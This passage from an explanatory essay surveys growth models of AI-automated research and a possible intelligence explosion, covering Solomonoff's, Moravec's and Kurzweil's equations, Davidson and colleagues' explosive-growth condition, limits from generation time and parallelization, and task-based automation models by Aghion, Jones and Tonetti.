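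The 2026 version also includes the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better method. This makes progress after full automation of coding somewhat slower, because one gain in taste can't lead to another until the company has trained the next model.

Superhuman taste may have more effect on how quickly AI research is forecast to accelerate than on whether it accelerates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't rely on superhuman taste. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035.

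### Mathematical talent and later research

All of these forms need evidence on how much ability contributes to discovery, and nearly all of that evidence comes from comparing people. One of the best studies, *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020), links contestants' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students, to their later careers. The data cover thousands of teenagers who competed between 1981 and 2000, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*The Misallocation of International Math Talent*, 2018). With each extra point, a contestant was more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, to receive many citations, and to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject.

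Each country sends only a few students, so even the weaker contestants were exceptional. If ability stopped mattering above some high level, scores within this group should have predicted little.

A high score might also help a career directly, by raising a student's confidence or helping them get into a better university, so the association between scores and research may overstate the effect of talent alone. Agarwal and Gaule say they can't test this direct effect of scores, and instead look at whether medals affect later success.

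Circumstances also mattered. Contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries, which works out to about a third fewer citations per paper. Some contestants from low-income countries left mathematics altogether, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of poorer research conditions alone. Still, a model that multiplies headcount by ability would assign both groups the same research effort, even though one received less than half as many citations as the other.

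*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang) extends the work to the other science Olympiads, which have about 1,000 medallists a year, and concludes that teenage competitions are a powerful signal of scientific talent.

### How abilities combine in a team

A modeller also has to decide how to combine the abilities of different people. In the AI Futures Model, a company's taste is the average across its researchers, and AI systems replace anyone they surpass. A company's best researchers may matter more than an average implies, because they set directions for everyone else. They would matter less if the weakest member held a team back. The table applies three rules for combining ability to a team of two.

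| Rule | Abilities 10 and 1 | Weaker member doubles | Stronger member doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones tested such rules in 2019 with data on scientific papers and patents. They gave each person an index of citation impact that takes account of every coauthor, and asked which kind of average of the members' indices best predicts the impact of their joint work. The best predictor was typically close to the harmonic mean, with a median ρ near −1. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019), people in every field also tend to work with others of similar impact. Under the harmonic mean, this raises the total impact. Two researchers with an index of 10 and two with an index of 1 produce a total of 11 if like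 works with like, but only 3.6 if each strong researcher takes a weak partner.

The index predicted the success of papers and patents outside the original sample, and it identified members of the US National Academy of Sciences better than existing measures did. But this doesn't show that weak team members cause weak results. A leading scientist may give a minor idea to a project with a student and keep the best ideas for work with equals, in which case the paper with the student would have had little impact anyway.

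Taken at face value, the harmonic mean severely limits what a brilliant AI system can add to a human team. In a team of two equals, replacing one of them with an infinitely able AI system only doubles the team's impact. The limit disappears if AI systems fill every role, so the result is more relevant to mixed teams than to fully automated research.

### Falling average ability as research expands

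Ability also affects how economists interpret the past. The share of the US workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people went into research first, later recruits were probably less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. At about half the average ability, a research workforce has to double just to supply the same effort as before. (Their model uses the headcount multiplier.)

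The estimate comes from earnings. Ekerdt and Wu use a national survey of graduates to identify scientists and engineers who do research and development, and census data to extend the record back to 1960. They then compare the earnings of people who moved into or out of research with the earnings of those who stayed where they were. Researchers who left for other work earned less than researchers who stayed, while graduates who moved into research earned more than graduates who remained outside it. People on the borderline between research and other work were therefore weaker than the average researcher but stronger than the average graduate in other work.

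Most of the decline came from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who do research fell, which slightly raised researchers' average ability.

This kind of decline should stop once the share of people in research stops rising, whereas a high β lasts. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that separating the two raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85, or about half a percentage point a year in Jones's form. The figure depends on how well pay reflects a person's contribution to knowledge and, for years without data on job changes, on an assumed shape for the distribution of ability.

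Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. In the appendix to the journal version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare two groups of young Americans, one followed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Ekerdt and Wu also find that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who first patented in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of each patent. They caution that the later inventors may lack experience rather than ability, particularly if the burden of knowledge has made experience slower to gain.

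AI research labour needn't follow this pattern, because every copy of an AI system is equally able. A company can therefore expand its AI workforce without lowering its average ability.

### Whether returns to intelligence run out

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that extra intelligence eventually stops being useful. They divide the economy into a physical sector, which acts on the world, and an intelligence sector, which directs that action. A better recipe helps a cook, for example, but no recipe makes dinner a thousand times more enjoyable. Even with perfect intelligence, people and machines could do no more than their physical limits allow.

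Their model has two ways to represent this. One is a CES function that combines the sectors, with physical output P and intelligence I as complements. The other is an exponent θ_I below 1 on the production of intelligence, so that doubling the inputs less than doubles I. Only the CES function produces a ceiling. Even with θ_I = 0.5, a millionfold increase in AI capital yields a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

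Kording and Marinescu support their case with evidence from several areas. In one study, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises among the top 3% of earners. Lewis Terman's long study of children with IQs above 140 found that many had only moderate success, and his team had tested and rejected two future Nobel laureates. The long fall in research productivity also fits the argument. Information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth, and early surveys of chatbot users found time savings of around 3–5%.

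Much of this evidence bears only indirectly on the claim. Pay at the very top depends on luck and ambition and doesn't measure discovery. Fewer than one child in a hundred has an IQ above 140, so it isn't surprising that some laureates came from the much larger group below the cut-off. A positive β lowers research productivity even if every researcher stays equally able, so falling productivity can't show that cleverer researchers would be no more useful. The Olympiad evidence, which does relate ability to research output, shows no sign of a plateau.

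The argument about physical limits is stronger and doesn't depend on the human evidence. But it holds physical capability fixed, whereas research can produce better machines and better ways of using them. Kording and Marinescu allow for part of this, noting that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones. They also note that patents in computing have become more innovative since the 1980s, so intelligence may have higher returns when people use it to improve intelligence.

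The range of quality among human researchers is also too narrow to settle the matter. If the AI Futures Model is about right, the best researcher in a thousand has four times the taste of the median one. If quality multiplies headcount, equipment is fixed, and the two have equal weights, a fourfold gain in quality raises research effort 1.91 times under a CES function with ρ = −0.2 and 2 times under Cobb-Douglas. No study of scientists' careers could detect that difference. A millionfold gain raises research effort 24 times under the CES function and 1,000 times under Cobb-Douglas. Human data therefore can't rule out either a ceiling just above the best human researcher or returns that continue far beyond that level.

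## Letting technology raise intelligence

The number and ability of human researchers change slowly, and last year's discoveries have little effect on either. By contrast, better chips and software let a laboratory run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which can then improve the chips and software further. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". In equations, cognitive input L now depends on the technology level A, while A still depends on L. Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly each responds to the other.

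### Early equations for the loop

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked how fast progress would go once machines could do computer science as well as people. Let L be the size of the computer science community, including AI, with the human community counted as 1. Let A be the computing power that a dollar buys, and m the yearly spending on artificial researchers. In this notation the model has two equations:

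dL/dt = m · A

(dA/dt)/A = k · L

In the first equation, spending adds artificial researchers, and each dollar adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Human researchers alone were doubling computing per dollar every four years, so k is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. With twice as many researchers, computing per dollar would double every two years.

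Dividing one equation by the other and integrating from L = A = 1 gives A in terms of L. Substituting that into the first equation leaves

dL/dt = (k/2) · (L² − 1) + m

Because of the L² term, doubling a large community quadruples the number of researchers it gains each year, so L reaches infinity at a finite date. The second equation is Romer's form with β = 0, which gives steady growth when the number of researchers is fixed, so L reaches infinity only because technology is allowed to add researchers.

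If m is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that L would then reach infinity in 4.62 years, compared with 11.11 years if m is 0.1 and 21.51 years if m is 0.01. (Exact integration gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper in the meantime.

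The middle case was Solomonoff's forecast for the decade after about 2025. In it, the community doubles after 5.3 years, reaches ten times its starting size after 9.8 years, and a hundred times only six weeks before the infinity. Solomonoff thought the hundredfold rise very likely but took the infinity as a sign that the equations no longer held. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling steadily, since their past fall had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

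In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times one person's capacity would do far more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas faster than people can by talking. This implies a crowding exponent above 1, whereas most economists assume it is below 1.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, linked world knowledge W to computer speed V. He began with V = e^W, on the grounds that independent innovations multiply one another. A better algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, and a better chip design might double the computation each circuit can do. The result then depends on who produces the knowledge:

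| Source of new knowledge | Equation | Computer speed |
|---|---|---|
| People working at a steady pace | dW/dt = 1 | V = e^t |
| Computers | dW/dt = V | V = −1/t, infinite at t = 0 |
| People and computers | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), infinite at t = 0 |

In the last row, the growth rate of computer speed is 1 + V. Suppose people working alone would double computer speed every two years. Growth would be less than 1% faster than that fourteen years before the singularity, and only about 1.5 times as fast three years before it. For most of the record, the increase in computer speed would look like an ordinary exponential.

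Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He therefore tried weaker relationships between V and W. With V = e^√W the model still reaches a singularity, but with V = W growth is exponential. If the speed of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to W, total computing power is W², and the model again reaches a singularity.

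### Double-exponential growth

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, starts with the weaker link between computer speed and knowledge, in which speed is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and knowledge grows in proportion to speed, dW/dt = c₂V. These equations give exponential growth at the rate c₁c₂.

Kurzweil thought this was too slow, because computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by 2005. He therefore added the resources that society spends on computing, N = c₃ · e^(c₄t), so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate of knowledge is then c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially, and

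W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · (e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, the same kind of growth that the rule dA/dt = A · log A produces, so it stays finite at every date.

The result depends on N growing at a fixed rate whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, questions this, since knowledge should make the economy richer and let it spend more on computers. Even a weak link changes the outcome. If N is proportional to W^0.1, then dW/dt is proportional to W^1.1, and knowledge that starts out growing by 35% a year reaches infinity in 29 years. If N is proportional to W itself, it takes less than three years.

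Kurzweil also derived a double exponential from dW/dt = W + W · ln W. The logarithm represents a network effect. Doubling the number of people on the internet makes it more valuable to each user, but less than twice as valuable. Kurzweil rejected faster forms mainly because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy. But such a limit is weak evidence about which form fits best before growth reaches it.

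The next table compares five versions of the link. Each starts from W = 1 with dW/dt = 1.

| dW/dt | W at t = 0.5 | W at t = 0.9 | W at t = 1.5 | W at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.65 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| W · (1 + ln W) | 1.91 | 4.3 | 33 | 190 million |
| W · (1 + (ln W)²) | 1.73 | 3.5 | 1.3 million | none: infinite at 1.57 |
| W² | 2 | 10 | none: infinite at 1 | none |
| e^(W − 1) | 1.69 | 3.3 | none: infinite at 1 | none |

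Squaring the logarithm turns a double exponential into a singularity, but at t = 0.9 the double exponential is still larger. The solution in the last row is also smaller than the double exponential at t = 0.9, but it reaches infinity at t = 1. A forecaster therefore can't use growth so far to predict which of these equations will grow fastest later.

None of the three authors gave a strong reason for a particular link. They also left out the rising difficulty of discovery.

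### Two technologies that improve each other

Davidson and colleagues include rising difficulty and separate the technologies that make up AI. In their simplest case there are two, software S and hardware quality H. Better chips let software researchers run more AI systems and experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. With units chosen to remove the constants, the system is

(dS/dt)/S = S^(−β_S) · H^a

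(dH/dt)/H = H^(−β_H) · S^b

The difficulty exponents β_S and β_H measure how much progress in each technology slows as that technology improves, after allowing for any help it gives to its own research. The exponents a and b measure the cross-effects, so a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up software progress by a%, and a 1% improvement in software speeds up hardware progress by b%.

Write g_S and g_H for the two growth rates. Differentiating shows how each one changes:

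(dg_S/dt)/g_S = a · g_H − β_S · g_S

(dg_H/dt)/g_H = b · g_S − β_H · g_H

Software progress speeds up when the ratio g_S/g_H is below a/β_S. Hardware progress speeds up when the same ratio is above β_H/b. Both can speed up together only if there is room between these two values, which requires

a · b > β_S · β_H

If the ratio starts outside this range, it moves into the range. For example, when software is growing too fast relative to hardware, software growth slows while hardware growth speeds up. Once both are accelerating, they keep accelerating, and growth is hyperbolic.

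Suppose β_S is 1 and β_H is 0.2, so their product is 0.2. Neither technology could sustain even exponential growth by itself. If each cross-effect is 0.4, their product is 0.16, which falls short of 0.2. If each is 0.5, their product is 0.25, which is enough. Because only the product matters, a strong effect of software on hardware can make up for a weak effect of hardware on software.

Even past the line, an explosion can be decades away. Suppose hardware quality starts out growing at 30% a year and software at the pace the long-run solution requires. With cross-effects of 0.6, both reach infinity after 33 years, but with 0.5 they take a century. With 0.4, growth fades, but so slowly that the growth rate takes 117 years to halve. After ten years, hardware would be growing at 33% a year with cross-effects of 0.5 and at 28% with 0.4.

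Solomonoff's model fits the same pattern, with AI researchers and computing per dollar as the two quantities. Constant spending at a given price adds a fixed number of researchers each year, so their percentage growth is inversely proportional to their number, which gives them an exponent of 1. Computing per dollar has a cross-effect of 1 on them. If chip research follows the standard research equation, the researchers' effect on chips is λ and the difficulty exponent is β, so the condition becomes λ > β, or r > 1. Solomonoff's explosion therefore still occurs under rising difficulty if the returns to hardware research are above 1. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 5.

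### From cross-effects to automated shares

Cross-effects are hard to observe, but the share of work AI does is easier to estimate. AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of the software they run. Suppose AI does a fraction f_S of the tasks in software research, and research effort is a Cobb-Douglas function of the tasks. A 1% rise in AI labour then raises effort by f_S% and the rate of discovery by λ_S · f_S%.

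That rise can come from either technology. Hardware's cross-effect on software is therefore λ_S · f_S, and software's help to its own research lowers its difficulty exponent from β_S to β_S − λ_S · f_S. The same holds for hardware, with f_H as the automated share. Putting these into the product condition and cancelling gives

f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H > 1

Here r_S and r_H are the returns to research, λ/β, in each technology. The condition compares an initial rise in AI labour with the further rise it causes. If AI labour rises by 1%, software eventually improves by f_S · r_S% and hardware by f_H · r_H%. If these add up to more than 1%, AI labour then rises by more than the initial 1%, and each round is larger than the last.

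### The loop through output

This condition assumes a fixed number of chips. In a whole economy, AI labour also produces goods and services, and people can spend some of the extra output on more chips, laboratories and factories.

Without automation, this loop weakens. If capital accounts for 40% of income, doubling all machines while labour stays the same raises output by only 32%, which isn't enough to keep doubling the machines. Better technology can strengthen the loop. In one older growth model that Sandberg reviews, capital helps produce new technology, and technology raises output, which pays for more capital. With a constant population, growth in the model becomes explosive if the exponent on capital in the research equation is larger than β, even though neither capital nor technology could sustain growth alone.

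Davidson and colleagues combine the economic loop with the technological ones. With all of them included, growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A/(1 − α) > 1

AI performs a share f_Y of the tasks in producing goods and services and a share f_A of the tasks in research on all other technology. The returns to that research are r_A. Capital's share of income is α, and labour's share is 1 − α. Each term measures how much a 1% rise in AI labour adds to AI labour through one route.

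The first term comes from production. AI performs a fraction f_Y of the tasks that make up labour's contribution, so 1% more AI labour directly raises output by (1 − α) · f_Y%. If people invest a constant share of output, capital rises by the same percentage, which raises output again by α times that percentage, and so on. With α = 0.4, the total is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 1.67, times the direct effect. This multiplier is 1/(1 − α), which cancels the labour share, 1 − α, so the stock of machines, including chips, rises by f_Y%.

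The second and third terms are the software and hardware loops. The fourth comes from research that makes the rest of the economy more productive. A 1% rise in AI labour eventually raises general productivity by f_A · r_A%, and reinvestment multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − α). The software and hardware terms have no such multiplier because better software and chips raise AI labour directly.

Chips also wear out, but this doesn't change the condition because explosive growth eventually outpaces any fixed rate of wear. Davidson and colleagues prove this with a method from Charles Jones's *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026). Trammell had found an error in the proof of a similar result from 2019, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave Jones a new, shorter proof.

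### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues set r at 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for other research, using historical records of research effort and progress. With a labour share of 0.6, the terms have these weights:

| Where AI does the work | Weight | Automated share that reaches the line by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
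| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 0.53 | none: 100% gives only 0.53 |
| All four equally | 7.53 | 13.3% |

Automating a little over 13% of the tasks in every sector is therefore enough for explosive growth. Automating just over 20% of hardware research is also enough, even with no automation elsewhere. Fully automating software research alone only brings growth to the threshold, where it is exponential, and very little automation anywhere else then makes it explosive.

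Fully automating production is also enough to reach the line, because machines that build machines can multiply exponentially without new technology. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research might not.

Hardware accounts for two thirds of the total weight, so the 13% figure depends mostly on r_H. The threshold would rise to 20% if r_H were 2.5 instead of 5, and to 28% if it were 1. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods. The weights in the table give a ratio of five for production and about nine for other research.

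Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The 50% for software fits an estimate of r_S that is near 1 and could be too high or too low. The 80% for chip production is harder to reconcile with the condition, which gives automated production a weight of exactly 1. Machines that only copy themselves grow exponentially, so acceleration would need some further gain, such as cheaper production at larger scale.

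### Growth below the line and dates above it

Automation raises growth substantially before it reaches the threshold. At 10% automation in every sector, about three quarters of each gain in AI labour comes back as a further gain, so the rounds add up to roughly four times the original one. If the human workforce grows at a constant rate, the simplified equations above imply that long-run output growth rises by a factor of (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f), where f is the share automated in every sector:

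| Share automated in every sector | Long-run output growth relative to no automation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 times |
| 8% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 3.6 times |
| 12% | 9.2 times |
| above 13.3% | explosive |

Davidson and colleagues put the share that doubles growth at 8%, close to the 7% that this formula gives. Raising the share from zero to 8% roughly doubles growth, and raising it another 5 or 6 percentage points makes growth explosive. In practice the threshold would be less sharp, because an economy just below it takes a long time to reach its new growth rate.

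The condition shows whether growth explodes, but not when. In the paper's simulations, output reaches infinity after 16 years if AI does 15% of the tasks in every sector, and after 9 years if it does 20%. (The paper's running text swaps these two figures, but more automation should bring the singularity sooner.) If AI does all the tasks in software research and 5% elsewhere, the singularity comes within six years.

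A case with a lower total in the condition can have an earlier date. The 20% case has a total of 1.51 and takes 9 years, while the software case has a total of 1.33 and takes less than six. The condition contains only the ratios r, but the date also depends on how fast each technology responds to research. Software responds quickly; according to the column, the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Each cycle of a loop that runs mainly through software therefore takes less time.

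Davidson and colleagues say their result shows what is possible. They assume a Cobb-Douglas function throughout, which rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. With such bottlenecks, growth can stay explosive only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach infinity, and that physical limits on building chips could slow the loop. They call the six-year figure a "back-of-the-envelope calibration".

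The simulated dates deserve less confidence than the condition. Much of the growth before a singularity happens in the last few years, when AI labour is far outside the range of the data used to estimate r. An economy can therefore follow the equations for a decade and still not reach a singularity near the simulated dates.

### The time each round takes

All of these equations treat feedback as continuous, so each improvement immediately starts to help with the next. In practice, AI developers have to train a model before it can do research, and chip makers have to build a factory. Ord calls the time needed for one feedback cycle the "generation time".

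A fixed generation time makes a singularity impossible, however strong the feedback. For example, if dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, A reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead take effect only every tenth of a year, and each round adds 0.1 · A², A is only 6.1 after a year. It passes 50 after 1.3 years and 26 million after 1.6, but it is finite at every date because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

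A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on all fit into one year, but the total time for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit, so no singularity occurs. When infinitely many rounds do fit, A reaches infinity even if each round adds only a fixed amount to it.

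Ord notes that Solomonoff's loop could meet this requirement in principle, because faster computers make the artificial researchers faster too. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so all the doublings finish within four years. In practice, a factory needs some minimum time to produce a new generation of chips. Other loops also have minimum times, from decades for a new way of printing chips, to months for training a model, to seconds for changing the software around it.

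Ord expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens the time each generation takes. Once that time reaches its minimum, he expects growth to settle into a faster exponential, then finally level off as AI approaches some limit on capability. The shorter the minimum time, the faster the exponential growth. If each generation improves AI by 10%, AI improves by 10% a year when a generation takes a year, and by a factor of 3.1 a year when it takes a month.

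This argument rules out growth that reaches infinity, which almost nobody expected, but not a dangerous or economically enormous acceleration. In the example with five-week rounds, the delay postpones the steep part of the curve by only about six months.

### How many researchers can work at once

The standard loop also assumes that laboratories can put any number of AI researchers to work, which Trammell (2026) disputes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others, as in the logarithmic form of the research equation.

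In Trammell's model, effective research input is either the research effort available or the amount that current methods of dividing up and coordinating the work can absorb, whichever is smaller. He calls these methods "parallelization technology". Research can improve them and so raise the amount they can absorb, for instance by producing a simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at once.

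A simple version of the model shows how this affects the loop. AI labour grows in proportion to A and the ceiling in proportion to A^π, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5. Suppose AI labour and the ceiling start out equal and technology is growing at 50% a year.

| π | Growth of technology | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | proportional to A^1.5 | 4 years |
| 0.75 | proportional to A^1.25 | 8 years |
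| 0.5 | proportional to A | never: growth stays exponential |

These rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If the ceiling keeps up with AI labour, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion may still happen but takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make growth accelerate forever. In the example, λ/β is 2 in every row, so we can't tell the cases apart from the historical returns to research.

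Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them, which is why past data show little sign of the ceiling. AI systems may start with a much higher ceiling than people, because new copies share the same training and can read one another's code and experiment logs. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of adding copies. More capable AI researchers could speed up progress even if the ceiling stayed fixed, since it limits how many can usefully work at once.

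Hardly anyone has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the number of agents that can usefully work together.

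## Adding automation that spreads task by task

The condition for explosive growth given above assumes that tasks combine through a Cobb-Douglas function, so tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck. The ceilings calculated earlier allow for bottlenecks but assume that machines do a fixed share of tasks. In reality, as machines multiply, the tasks left to people become more of a bottleneck, while machines also take over some of those tasks. Whether growth accelerates depends on which process is faster.

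### More machines and fewer human tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built a model that contains both processes. Let M be the amount of machine labour, N the number of people and f the share of tasks that machines do. If machines and people each spread evenly over their own tasks, output is

Y = [f · (M/f)^ρ + (1 − f) · (N/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The same function can describe research effort, with M as AI labour and N as human researchers. At σ = 0.5, where ρ is −1, it simplifies to

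Y = 1/[f²/M + (1 − f)²/N]

Suppose the share of tasks that are automated, f, rises from 0.5 to 0.75. People now have half as many tasks to cover, so their effective number, N/(1 − f)², rises fourfold. The effective number of machines, M/f², falls by more than half because the same machines must cover more tasks. Automation therefore works like making people more productive while removing machines, a result Aghion and colleagues call surprising. It raises output only if there are more machines per machine task than people per human task. If tasks were substitutes, the two effects would be reversed.

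Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If people must always do 5% of the tasks, output at σ = 0.5 can never exceed 400 times N, however many machines there are. Output eventually grows only as fast as the number of people, or as fast as people get better at those tasks. For research, this brings back the semi-endogenous result, in which technology grows at r times the growth rate of the human research workforce. If machines do every task, Y equals M. Machines then help produce more and better machines, and growth can be hyperbolic.

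There is also a case in between, in which the share of human tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Let n be the growth rate of the number of people and x the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Once machines are plentiful, output grows at the rate

n + x/(1 − σ)

With σ = 0.5 and x = 2%, research effort grows by 4% a year even if the number of human researchers stays constant. At β = 3.1, that supports technology growth of 1.3% a year, the same rate that a human research workforce growing by 4% a year would support.

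Aghion and colleagues used this case to explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth accelerate. An earlier model by Joseph Zeira, which combined tasks through a Cobb-Douglas function, implied that automation should raise both the growth rate and the share of income going to owners of machines, but both were fairly stable in the twentieth century. When tasks are complementary, machine-made goods become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as William Baumol had observed of farming and manufacturing. In a simulation where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows steadily and the machines' share of income levels off at about a third, so people still earn about two thirds while doing an ever smaller fraction of the tasks.

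### How fast automation has to be

According to Davidson and colleagues, automation offsets bottlenecks only if, for every 1% rise in the ratio of AI labour to human labour, machines take over at least (1 − σ)% of the tasks that people still do.

The condition follows from the output equation. When f is close to 1, a 1% rise in M/N lowers the ratio of the machine term to the human term by (1 − σ)/σ%, and automating 1% of the remaining human tasks raises that ratio by 1/σ%. The two effects cancel if machines take over (1 − σ)% of the remaining human tasks for each 1% rise in M/N. The steady path in Aghion and colleagues meets this condition exactly, because machines there grow at the same rate as output, x/(1 − σ).

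At σ = 0.5, each 1% rise in AI labour requires automating 0.5% of the remaining human tasks. The table shows research effort relative to its starting level, with the number of human researchers held constant. At the start, AI does half the tasks, and there is as much AI labour as human labour.

| AI labour | No further automation | 0.25% of remaining tasks per 1% rise | 0.5% of remaining tasks per 1% rise |
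|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 193 | 4,030 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 1,990 | 400,000 |

In the last column, research effort eventually rises in proportion to AI labour, and by the bottom row people do only 0.05% of the tasks. In the middle column, they still do 1.6% of the tasks by that row, which is enough to make research effort 200 times lower than in the last column.

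Falling behind weakens the feedback loop but doesn't necessarily stop it. In the middle column, 1% more AI labour eventually adds only 0.5% to research effort, so a software-only loop would need returns to research above 2, rather than above 1, to explode.

Automation would have to spread very quickly if AI labour grows as fast as some forecasts assume. In the conservative scenario of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort rises fivefold a year. If the ratio of AI to human labour rose that fast, machines would have to take over more than 55% of the remaining human tasks every year at σ = 0.5, and 68% at σ = 0.3.

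### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast automation has progressed and use the estimates to simulate the future. Their model also has complementary tasks (σ = 0.3), and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply.

When a task switches from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti compare this with new firms' contribution to growth. Apple and Google added little in their first year, but a great deal if one counts everything they did later.

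If *s* is the share of income that goes to machines and other capital, productivity growth is

baseline growth + s · (growth of machine productivity − growth of human productivity)

Both productivities measure performance at a given task. The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, as well as any other source of growth that affects all tasks equally.

To separate these parts, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. No such record exists, so they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches and summarizes sources. They asked it to list the essential tasks in an industry, such as a hundred tasks in car making, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in various years. In its estimates, the automated share for US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human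 tasks each year.

With σ = 0.3, automation at that rate should raise output per worker by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4% a year. In the data, output per worker adjusted for labour's share of income grew by 2.3%, so the baseline is about −0.1%. In this calculation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Since capital received 35% of income on average, that difference accounts for all of the 1.2% annual growth in productivity.

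The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If firms had automated tasks with low labour costs first, a given rate of automation would have contributed less.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. At least 87% of productivity growth in private business would have disappeared. Machines would have become enormously productive at tasks that were already cheap, and capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero instead of 42%. This scenario is the historical counterpart of the column in the table where automation stops.

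### Two futures and three endings

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti add a research equation with λ = 1 and φ = −2, which in the notation used here means that β is 3 and the returns to research are one third. Research uses a constant share of the economy's output instead of a separate workforce, so automating the production of goods automates research to the same extent. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. This raises output, and with it the amount spent on research.

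Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model in two ways. In both, people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. In the calibration that continues historical patterns, machines improve at the rate estimated for private business, which is 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

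Each calibration has three versions, which differ only in what happens to the last tasks.

| The last tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth if history continues | Growth if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% | falls to zero | eventually falls to 0.5% | eventually falls to 0.5% |
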